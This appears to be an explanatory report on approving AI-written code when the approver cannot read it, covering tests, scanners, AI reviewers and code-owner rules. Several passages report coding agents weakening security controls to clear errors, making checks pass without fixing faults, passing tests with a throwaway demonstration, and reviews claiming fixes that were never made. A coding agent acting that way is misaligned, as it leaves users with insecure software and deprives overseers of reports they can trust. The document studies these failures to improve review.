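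Overload is harder to assess, because none of these experiments gave reviewers a realistic queue of changes. *Modern Code Review*, a course text that draws on older research, puts the limits of effective review at 200 to 400 lines of code and 60 to 90 minutes. These are useful rules of thumb, but the limits probably vary with the reviewer and the kind of code. Coding agents can easily produce changes of more than 400 lines. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 27% of those who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve mentioned their size, their number or the strain of reviewing them.

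Overload and automation bias can also occur together, as in the research on complacency. An engineer with a dozen pull requests waiting might skip a file because the agent's summary sounds reassuring, even though they would have opened it if a junior colleague had written it. That is automation bias, although the queue triggered it. If they would have skipped the colleague's file too, the cause is overload alone.

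These results don't establish what percentage of mistaken approvals in code review is due to automation bias. To measure that, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same faulty change, with and without an AI's suggestions and summary, and compare how many approve it. Experiments that give reviewers an AI-written review, such as the one with 29 developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), come fairly close to this design. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (late 2026) still listed automation bias and fatigue among the questions for future controlled and field studies.

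Telling engineers not to trust AI, a common remedy, will probably achieve little, since most of them say they already trust it less than they trust people. There is better evidence for asking them to review a change specifically for security, which can be done in one sentence.

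## What do automated checks catch when the approver cannot?

A product manager can benefit from automated checks without understanding the code, and the checks examine every file equally thoroughly. They are best at finding faults that look the same in every program. Most checks miss the fault in the invoice page because it depends on one company's rule about who may see what.

| Check | How it works | Likely result on the invoice page |
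|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run part of the program and compare the result with the expected one | Pass, unless a test logs in as a second customer |
| Static analysis | Searches the code for known faulty patterns | No alert |
| Secret scanning | Searches the code for passwords and access keys | No alert, since the page contains none |
| Package checking | Compares the program's outside packages with lists of known vulnerabilities | No alert, since the fault is in the company's own code |
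| Dynamic scanning | Sends attack-like requests to the running application | No alert, unless the scanner has two accounts |

### Tests, and who thinks of them

A typical test of the invoice page and one that would expose the fault differ by a single number:

- Log in as customer 88, request invoice 1041, expect the invoice.
- Log in as customer 89, request invoice 1041, expect a refusal.

The faulty page passes the first test because customer 88 owns the invoice, but it fails the second. Running the second test on every later change would also catch accidental removal of the ownership check.

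The test is easy to write, but someone has to think of it. The product manager's request didn't mention other customers, so if the agent writes both the code and the tests from that request, it will probably leave them out of both.

Experiments show that when agents write their own tests, the code and the tests can both miss part of the requirement. This happened in most of the failed solutions in *TDD-Agent* (2026), which passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build features in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden ones. For stages where the agent's own tests passed in some runs and failed in others, the hidden tests accepted 52.9% of the runs with passing self-tests and 47.9% of those with failing ones, so the self-test result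 was barely informative. Hidden tests can be harsh, however, and some of the failures came from mismatched names that kept the tests from running.

AI-written tests also reject good code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests from a specification alone, then ran those tests on a correct program written by people. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the test suites accepted it. The suites rejected between 13% (Claude Fable 5) and 84% (GLM-5.2) of wrong programs, but those figures rest on only 7 to 20 projects per model.

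*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) planted small faults in working code and counted how many the tests caught. Tests written by three coding agents caught 69% on average, compared with 54% for the projects' human-written tests. AI is therefore quite good at writing tests that detect changes to existing code. But a planted fault usually alters code that is already there, such as turning `<` into `>`. The invoice page has no ownership condition to alter, so its tests could score well without ever checking whether a second customer could open the invoice.

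*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends breaking code on purpose to confirm that the tests fail, especially when one agent wrote both the code and the tests. A company could do this with its access rules by removing the ownership condition from a page and seeing whether any test fails.

Giving an agent good tests doesn't guarantee a good program. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could use the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration, while the library they were supposed to build was unused or missing.

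The product manager can still contribute without programming. "A customer who requests someone else's invoice must be refused" is a complete requirement in plain language, and an agent can turn it into a test. The company could also apply that requirement to every page that shows customer data, so nobody has to remember it.

### When maintainers reject code that passes

Even tests that experienced programmers wrote for their own projects accept a lot of code that those projects would reject. The best evidence is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The paper used solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, which counts a problem as solved if the solution passes the tests.

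METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions, so METR scaled the AI results to this baseline. A model with 34% of its solutions accepted would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

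Some of the rejected solutions failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A product manager might reasonably accept some of that untidy code in a small internal tool, though somebody will have to maintain it.

The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected change. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, and current models may well do better.

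Tests can also reject valid code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because people wrote them to validate one specific change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one.

### Static analysis

Static analysis can find some vulnerabilities that nobody thought to test for. Many of its rules trace data through a program. For example, text that a user types must not become part of a database command, because that would allow SQL injection. That rule holds for practically any program, so a security specialist can write it once and everyone can use it.

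Such scanners still make many mistakes on AI-written code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers check 1,080 samples by hand, each for one particular weakness, and compared the results with those of two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep. The reviewers found that 39% of the samples were vulnerable. For every 100 samples, the reported detection rates work out roughly as follows:

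| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable samples caught, out of 39 | 13 | 21 |
| Vulnerable samples missed | 26 | 18 |
| Sound samples wrongly flagged, out of 61 | 7 | 19 |

CodeQL passed about 80% of the samples, and about a third of those were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all samples. A sample that passed was therefore only slightly more likely to be safe than the average sample. The code came from GPT-4o, an old model, and from tasks that make a particular mistake likely, so ordinary code would contain fewer flaws, but the scanners would still miss the same kinds.

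Results also depend on the programming language. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL caught nearly all the vulnerable cases in a standard set of Java injection tests, but also flagged 51% of the safe ones. CodeQL did much worse on the Python version.

Static analysis is more accurate when its rules match the expected mistake. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CodeQL with 41 rules, 12 of them written for the test scenarios. A manual check of 40 results found only one false alarm and two missed flaws.

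Nobody can write a rule like that for every company's invoices. Duarte and colleagues describe an invoice page that has almost the same fault. The same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents, and the ownership check might be elsewhere in the program. A scanner could flag every place where a program fetches a record by number, but most of those alerts would be false.

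Duarte and colleagues ran both scanners on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications. Neither scanner found any of the flaws. Semgrep raised 6,398 other alerts, an average of 213 per flaw.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) compared 69 pieces of code before and after their developers repaired an access-control flaw. CodeQL flagged none of the vulnerable versions it could analyze; its only rule for this kind of flaw covers a language not in the sample. On average across projects, Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, so its alerts were almost unrelated to whether the flaw was present.

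Both teams were presenting new tools, so they had a reason to choose cases that older tools miss. But they tested different flaws and got nearly the same result, and the explanation is convincing. Their own tools, which use AI to work out what each page should allow, did much better.

### Probing the running application

Dynamic scanners attack a running copy of the application, so they can find problems that don't appear in the code, such as a badly configured server. In Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, the author used several methods on 12 small web applications written by Claude Code and confirmed 75 problems:

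| Found by | Problems |
|---|---|
| Static analysis only | 28 |
| Dynamic scanning only | 24 |
| Manual testing only | 11 |
| More than one method | 12 |

The small overlap is a good reason to use several checks. But many of the problems were minor, and the severity ratings mattered more than the totals. The most severe automated alert, for SQL injection, was false. The most severe real flaw let an attacker forge login tokens and take over accounts, because the secret used to sign those tokens was written in the code. Only manual testing confirmed this flaw. The exact proportions are unreliable because the study covered 12 applications and one person judged the results.

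An ordinary dynamic scanner might request invoice 1042 on the invoice page, but it would receive a normal invoice, and nothing in the response would trigger an alert. Testing with a second account, as in the test with customer 89, shows whether one customer can open another's invoice.

Yang and colleagues used two low-privilege accounts to confirm each of the 112 previously unknown flaws they found in popular applications. *AuthProbe* (2026) automates a similar approach for recruitment software, using several identities to look for records that a user can access but shouldn't. It works on a running service without the source code. Someone still has to specify which records each account should see, and the scanner can only test the parts of the application it reaches. Even so, this is probably the most useful automated check for a company whose approvers can't read code, because the result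 is easy to understand.

### Leaked keys and outside packages

Secret scanners look for text that resembles a password or an access key. Many services start their keys with the same few characters, which makes them easy to recognize. Even to a non-programmer, it is fairly clear that the remedy is to cancel the key and issue a new one.

A disguised key is harder to catch. Deng and colleagues found a project whose instructions told the agent to shift the letters of an OpenAI key by one or two places, supposedly to make it safe to publish, and the agent did so. The shifted key no longer starts like an OpenAI key, so a pattern scanner would probably miss it, but anyone who reads the code can reverse the shift. In another project, the agent created database backups and assumed the user would keep them out of the public repository, but the user published them, including email addresses and scrambled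 passwords.

Package checkers compare the names and versions of outside packages with published warnings. They can't detect whether the program uses the vulnerable part of a package, and counting their alerts can be misleading. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two agents build 400 web applications, half of them with detailed security requirements. The requirements cut total alerts per application by about a third and high-severity alerts in the applications' own code by nearly half. But they also roughly doubled the number of packages, and high-severity package alerts increased as well.

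A manager who looked only at the package alerts would conclude that asking for security had made the applications worse. Low counts can also mislead. The Python package checker gave no severity ratings, so none of its 676 alerts could count as high-severity. The PHP applications had no package alerts because no package checker ran on them.

AI can also invent the name of a package. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else, but an attacker may have registered the invented name and filled the package with harmful code. Checking a list of known vulnerabilities won't catch the package if nobody has reported it yet. A company can avoid the problem by allowing only packages on an approved list, a rule that a non-expert can follow without judging the package.

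One application in Deng and colleagues' audit called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The program handled the error silently and kept running without effective encryption, so the feature still appeared to work.

### Two exposed databases

The most instructive real cases involve databases that visitors' browsers query directly. Supabase, a database service popular with vibe coders, works this way. Every visitor's browser receives a public key, and the database relies on *row-level security*, a set of rules about which records each person may read or change. For the invoices, two possible rules would be:

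`USING (true)`

`USING (customer_id = auth.uid())`

One access rule for a table of invoices might let everyone read every invoice, while another lets customers read only their own. Both rules are valid, so a scan that checks only whether the table has a rule will pass either one.

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, noticed that he could read the user table of a site built with Lovable, a rival platform. He and a colleague then used a script to examine 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of them (10.3%) had inadequate access rules, and that the exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and access keys. The script checked only home pages and never logged in, so it could have missed other projects with the same problem.

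Lovable added a security scan that April. Palmer wrote that it "merely checks for the existence of any RLS policy" (row-level security), not whether the policy was correct. A month later, Palmer went back to the first site. Its rules now seemed to work for requests from logged-in users, but Palmer could bypass them completely by removing the login information from a request, and could even add a record marked as paid. Palmer's employer competes with Lovable, but the test was simple and specific. The criticism applies to the scan as it was in spring 2025.

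On Lovable, the person who builds an application normally also decides to publish it. The company disputes the vulnerability on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Palmer suspected that many builders didn't understand the access rules, which would make them non-expert approvers. But he didn't identify all of the builders, and he says a Lovable employee maintained the site he retested.

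The approver is clearer at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for it, according to SecurityBrief UK. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found the site's Supabase key within minutes in January 2026. The database had no row-level security, so the key let them edit posts and gave them access to private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million agents' access tokens. Wiz mentions no separate approval before launch, so Schlicht was probably the only approver.

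The useful check here was to send a request without logging in and see whether private data came back. A secret scanner could have drawn attention to the wrong problem, the key in the code. Supabase intends that kind of key to be public, and hiding it would not have fixed the database.

The repair also took more than switching on one setting. Moltbook first secured three tables, then four more. Wiz then found that outsiders could still change posts and, after a fix, found more exposed tables. The repair took about three hours with expert help. A founder working alone might have stopped after the first fix, because the original request would no longer have worked.

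These exposures continue. In a 2026 audit, Deng and colleagues found a live healthcare platform that exposed a large volume of customer information through broken access control.

### Warnings and the power to override

A non-expert approver can obey a check that blocks a change, but has no good way to judge a warning. Andročec's 400 applications averaged about 17 alerts each, even after likely false ones were removed. Most were minor, and nobody had confirmed that any were exploitable. A product manager who sees 17 warnings can ignore them, call an engineer or ask the agent to get rid of them.

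Asking the agent to fix a problem can make the code less secure. In Deng and colleagues' audit, 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities arose when an agent fixed a visible problem by weakening a security control. One agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with the username and password written in the code. An agent allowed to edit the tests or the scanner's settings could also make a check pass without fixing the fault, so those files need protection from both the agent and the approver directing it.

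Deng and colleagues recommend blocking a change when the agent has recognized a security risk but not resolved it, because agents often left only a comment or warning. At the rates Firouzi and Ghafari measured, however, a company that blocked on every Semgrep alert would stop about 40 of every 100 samples, nearly half of them wrongly. People who lose that much work to false alarms will look for a way around the check.

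Automatic blocking makes more sense when the result is clear, such as when a check finds an unapproved package or a logged-out request that returns customer data. Less certain alerts should go to someone who can assess them.

A check meant to block a change must also be able to stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate that can stop the work. If the product manager can dismiss a failed check, it is only a warning. For a check to stop a founder who also administers the repository, someone else must hold the power to override it, and the founder must be willing to wait for their answer.

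## Can an AI reviewer replace the missing expert?

An AI reviewer could catch the fault on the invoice page even if nobody had written a rule or a test for it. It can read the database instruction, detect that nothing limits the result to the logged-in customer, and leave a comment. The best AI reviewers now find most of the known bugs in tests based on real code changes. But they still miss many, and someone has to decide what to do about their comments, a decision a product manager often can't make.

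### What an AI reviewer does

An AI reviewer is usually the same kind of model that writes code, with different instructions. It receives the pull request's title and description, the added and removed lines, and often a copy of the whole repository to search. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that review agents spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching code and only 8% running it. The reviewer then lists its findings, which on GitHub typically appear as comments beside the relevant lines, many with replacement code that the author can accept.

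An AI reviewer's power depends on how the organization sets it up. Copilot's reviews on GitHub are only advice by default, while other companies let the AI block a change, and Intercom lets AI approve some changes alone. A non-expert can easily dismiss a comment they don't understand, but a block at least forces them to respond. When AI approves a change alone, its review may be the only one the code gets.

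### How many bugs it finds

Yang, He and colleagues built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from 1,800 past changes that each introduced a bug. Of these, 1,000 came from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the merge, and the rest were merged and fixed later.

Each agent reviewed the change without being told that it contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. It succeeded if the known bug was among its top five findings, as decided by a majority of three AI judges. These are some of the results for the open-source projects:

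| Reviewer | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | $2.97 |

Opus 5 found 72% of the bugs overall, compared with 48% for Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. The bugs discovered after the merge are more interesting here because they had already escaped whatever review the project did.

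CRBugBench doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per change, and each change had one known bug, so most of the findings must have been about something else. They could have been other real bugs, minor points or mistakes, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them.

The paper also reports that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and Opus 5 together catch 82%. The 50% follows from the study's design, in which people had by definition caught half of the bugs, so it doesn't measure human skill. The 82% is that half plus the 64% of the other half that Opus 5 caught.

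### Changes that get past it

Agents did worse on large changes and on those that mixed several kinds of file, such as code, tests and settings. They also did worse on bug fixes, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke. Severe bugs were easier to find than minor ones. The programming language and the size of the repository made no clear difference.

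Visibility in the changed lines helped most, multiplying the odds of finding a bug by 2.6. Of the open-source bugs, 46% were visible there, compared with only 23% of those in the private repositories, where detection fell by up to 25.5%. The difference in visibility explained about a fifth of that drop. Companies with large private codebases should therefore expect worse results than those in the table.

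The fault on the invoice page is only partly visible in this sense. The database instruction is in the change, but shared code elsewhere might already check who owns the invoice, and the reviewer would have to look for it. Agents opened the faulty file in 96% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56%. A change's description can also mislead them.

Yang, He and colleagues conclude that AI can work without human review only on narrow changes with little at stake. Most of them work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, the tool that ran the reviews. Their conclusion therefore goes against their employer's commercial interest. Newer models have come out since, and the share of missed bugs has probably fallen further.

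### Plausible but wrong patches

A list of six findings can include the right one simply because it is long, but a reviewer that decides whether code is accepted has to say yes or no. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested such decisions on 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, so an approver who relied on those tests would have accepted every one. Stricter tests and a later check against written rules showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct.

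Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering. They could read the code and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, out of 55 | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 |
| | Medium | 26 | 2 |
| | High | 25 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 |
| | Medium | 33 | 3 |
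| | High | 27 | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 |
| | Medium | 35 | 7 |
| | High | 28 | 4 |

The AI reviewers rarely rejected correct patches, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong ones. Suppose one in six incoming patches is wrong, about the rate that the stricter tests found among Django patches that had passed the standard tests. Using Opus 5.5 at medium effort as the reviewer would then raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%. That is a useful improvement, but about one accepted patch in eleven would still be wrong.

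The 45% figure may be too harsh. An AI model examined the 55 wrong patches and judged that, for 32 of them, the original request might not require the behavior that the stricter test checked. It found only six clear violations of the request, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of those. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but the reviewers may have been right to accept some of the others.

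Another result is more worrying for approvers who look only at the verdict. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their feedback. AI models did this classification too, and no person checked it. The reviewer's instructions may have contributed to these passes. They allowed it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, and told it to treat security remarks as feedback. Under these instructions, a reviewer could report that the invoice page lacks an ownership check and still pass the patch. A company that uses an AI reviewer as a gate should check which problems the reviewer's instructions treat as reasons to block a patch.

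Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI reviewer check every push, and Zhang is a member of Trust My Bot. Wang declares no competing interests. The main finding does not favor the product, but correcting the labels after the reviews were finished improved the reviewers' results. Under the original labels, Opus accepted at least 55% of the wrong patches. An Opus 5.5 agent also wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper.

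### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

The obvious response to missed flaws is to add another reviewer. Take 100 flawed changes and two reviewers, A and B, that each miss 30% of flaws. Reviewer A lets 30 through. If B's mistakes have nothing to do with A's, B misses 30% of those 30, and 9 flawed changes get past both. If B fails on exactly the same changes as A, all 30 get through and B has added nothing. In general:

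*share missed by both = share A misses × share of A's misses that B also misses*

The last number matters most, and it can't be calculated from B's overall detection rate. If B misses 60% of the flaws that A missed, for example, 18 flawed changes get through.

In Shen and colleagues' data, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors were independent, they would both have accepted about 13 of the same patches, but they both accepted 21. Haiku accepted 51% of the wrong patches overall but 81% of those that Opus had accepted, so it was a much weaker second reviewer than its overall score suggests. Some of this overlap may come from patches that were arguably acceptable, which both models could have been right to accept.

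Yang, He and colleagues also tried pooling reviews. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each found 56% to 58% of the open-source bugs. If their misses were independent, the three together would find about 92%. The pooled review found 60%, at about three and a half times the cost of using Sol alone. An agent merged the three reviews into one list and may have dropped some correct findings, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. Asking Sol for a more comprehensive list worked slightly better and cost no more.

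### When one model family writes and reviews

Shared errors are a particular concern when the same model writes and reviews the code, which is common. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 928 GitHub conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 872 of them the same agent had written the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a separate specification, such a reviewer can only check the code against itself, not against what people wanted. For the invoice page, neither the author nor the reviewer would have a written rule about who may see an invoice.

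Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same company or share an architecture. Matching errors were also more likely between more accurate models, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by two different models. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code, that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. If the reviewers' misses had been independent, the total would have been about 96. However, GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed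 pair, although Claude scored higher on the code alone. The study has one author, relies on automatic matching of findings to errors, and has no raw output for the Claude reviews.

A model can still catch many of its own mistakes if someone asks it to check. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code after a logic-checking program had proved it vulnerable, and they recognized the problem in 70 of 89 cases. They were looking specifically for security problems, and the test included no safe code, so it doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms.

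Using another company's model as the reviewer can even make things worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then had each model review both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and its final version replaced the draft.

| Author | Correct without review | Correct after Claude's review | Correct after GPT-5.5's review |
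|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of its own work fixed three solutions and broke three others. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. On this evidence, the reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its independence, so a company should probably use a different model for review only if that model is also strong. However, contest problems come with complete instructions, so these results are weak evidence about flaws that come from breaking an unstated rule.

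### A person and an AI together

People and AI seem likely to miss different problems, so together they should catch more. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* tested this with 29 professional developers, who completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs containing planted problems. The developers worked alone on a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review on another third. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had prepared but presented as AI-generated.

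| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews led developers to report more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. The developers did not find more of the planted problems, which two outside programmers rated as the most serious. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, but even a complete review did not appear to save time, because the developers still had to read and check it.

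GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the AI and the developers had searched independently, their combined findings would have covered roughly 71%. Instead, developers who started with the AI's list mostly stayed on the lines it mentioned. The paper recommends showing the AI's comments only after reviewers have finished their own inspection.

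GPT-4 is now very old, the programs were at most 528 lines long, and there were only 24 reviews in each group. Current models would probably produce a better list of issues. The developers kept 89% of what GPT-4 reported and nearly everything in the complete review, so the result depended largely on the quality of the list they were given. A product manager who can't add findings of their own would depend on it even more.

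### What people say that AI doesn't

Zhong and colleagues compared human and AI feedback in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of AI comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. People did this too, but they used 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on AI-written code to try to understand the change, such as by asking why the author had removed something. People also explained the project's conventions, which AI rarely did.

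Those questions can expose a missing requirement. For example, an engineer might ask who should be able to open an invoice, and the product manager would know the answer. AI reviewers usually state a problem and propose a fix in the same comment, and their comments scored as much harder to read. About 86% of the conversations they started ended without a reply.

Projects adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. However, AI made more than three times as many suggestions, so projects adopted similar numbers from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. In a sample of 383 AI suggestions that projects had not adopted, 29% were incorrect, and for 24%, the developer had chosen a different fix. Somebody who understood the code had to sort through the AI suggestions, rejecting five for each one adopted.

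### The case for AI review

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI can now replace human inspection. AI does have some advantages over human reviewers, who are often tired or in a hurry. Many reviewers in Braz and colleagues' first experiment missed a vulnerability even after a warning. An AI reviewer reads the fiftieth change of the day as carefully as the first. A review with Opus 5 takes about ten minutes and costs about $3, while one with Haiku 5.5 costs less than a cent. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 Opus reviews, none of the verdicts changed, though with such a small sample the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as about 16%.

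AI review is also better than no review, which is the realistic alternative for a founder working alone and for many agent-written changes in open-source projects. A founder working alone should therefore use it. Even a reviewer that misses half of the serious flaws halves the number that reach customers, provided the founder correctly fixes the flaws it finds and doesn't become less careful because of it.

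The hard part is acting correctly on an AI reviewer's findings. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that didn't exist. In the same research, people who could tell real bugs from false ones and worked with an AI reported fewer false bugs than the AI alone.

### When the author and the reviewer disagree

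Suppose the AI reviewer comments that the invoice page may show customers other people's invoices, and the coding agent replies that the login system already prevents this. Both statements sound plausible. An engineer would check the login code to see which is true, but the product manager can't read the code and needs some other way to decide.

Always siding with the AI reviewer is risky. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that AI reviewers can criticize correct code and defend the criticism persuasively, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, where the reviewer's judgment always prevailed, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working solutions and repaired only three failing ones.

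If the manager always sides with the author, the review is pointless. The manager also can't rely on being told that a problem has been fixed. In 11% of the unadopted suggestions that Zhong and colleagues examined, a participant said the issue was fixed, but there was no matching change in the code.

A non-expert can't rely on severity labels to identify the correct findings either. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other model families labeled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the findings that matched no planted error. A third AI may help, but it could make the same mistake as the AI that wrote the code or the one that reviewed it.

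A demonstration is more useful than another opinion. Of the 232 reviews in which the Claude 5.5 models rejected a patch, 216 included a specific input and its result, or a command the reviewer had run. The product manager could ask for a similar demonstration here, and the test with a second customer's account would settle the question without anyone reading the code.

This works only when the reviewer raises the problem. If both AIs overlook the missing condition, the manager sees a tidy summary, passing tests and an approving review, with no disagreement to investigate. *The End of Code Review* concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while an AI may silently approve. It recommends requiring several different models to agree, which would help to the extent that the models fail on different changes.

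## When does sign-off by a qualified engineer work?

An engineer could approve the invoice page instead of the product manager, but this would help only if the change reached someone who knows the billing system and has time to read it. A company can use software settings to require that the change go to such an engineer, but those settings can't ensure that the engineer reads the code.

### Getting the change to the right person

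A protected branch can refuse a change until a particular person approves it. On GitHub, a company names those people, called *code owners*, in a file that matches folders to individuals or teams:

`/billing/ @acme/payments-engineers`

If the company also turns on the matching setting, nobody can merge a change to the billing folder without an owner's approval, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

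*Separation of duties* means that the person who writes a change can't also accept it. GitHub stops people from approving their own pull requests, and two optional settings tighten the rule. One cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards. The other requires the most recent changes to be approved by someone other than the person who pushed them, whoever opened the pull request. Both matter more with coding agents, which can rewrite a page minutes after an engineer has read it. Suppose the engineer insists on an ownership check, sees it added and approves the page. The manager then asks the agent to simplify the code, and the agent removes the check. Without the first setting, the old approval still counts.

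Rules that require a code owner's approval can fail without anyone breaking them. If the agent puts the invoice page in a new folder that has no owner, the rule doesn't apply. The ownership file may also name the wrong people, such as a billing team that includes the product manager. When code has several owners, any one of them can approve it, according to GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*, so a designer who co-owns a folder with a payments engineer can approve a payment change alone. Administrators can also let named people skip pull requests.

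Agents make it harder to say who the author is. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that in public GitHub projects, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. A company that wants an independent second opinion should count the developer as the author.

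Even the right owner can approve a change without reading it. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" on a team at Google, where developers facing a constant stream of small requests start clicking "Approve" by reflex. To avoid 12-hour delays between time zones, the team also lets reviewers approve a change on the condition that its tests pass. This is sensible if the reviewer has read the code and only the test run is outstanding. But an engineer who relied on the tests alone would approve the invoice page, because its tests pass.

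### Thirty hours and 200 changes

Suppose a company has five senior engineers who can each spend six hours a week on review. Together they can review 60 changes carefully, at half an hour each. AI then raises output to 200 changes a week. If the engineers divide their time equally, each change gets nine minutes. If they still spend half an hour on each change they review, 140 changes (70%) go unreviewed. Reviewing all 200 for half an hour each would take 100 hours a week, or about 17 engineers.

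The company could instead send only the 40 riskiest changes for full review, which takes 20 hours. How well this works depends on how many of the dangerous changes are among those 40. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's model for scoring the risk of each change. In the paper's example, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause production incidents.

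Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of the company's 200 changes contain a serious flaw, and that an engineer finds 60% of such flaws in half an hour but only 20% in nine minutes. If the company can sort changes by risk as well as in Meta's example, the riskiest 20 will include 12 of the flawed ones, so the riskiest 40 will include at least 12.

| How the engineers spend their time | Flawed changes they look at | Flaws they find |
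|---|---|---|
| Nine minutes on each of the 200 | 20 | 4 |
| Half an hour on 60 chosen at random | 6 | About 4 |
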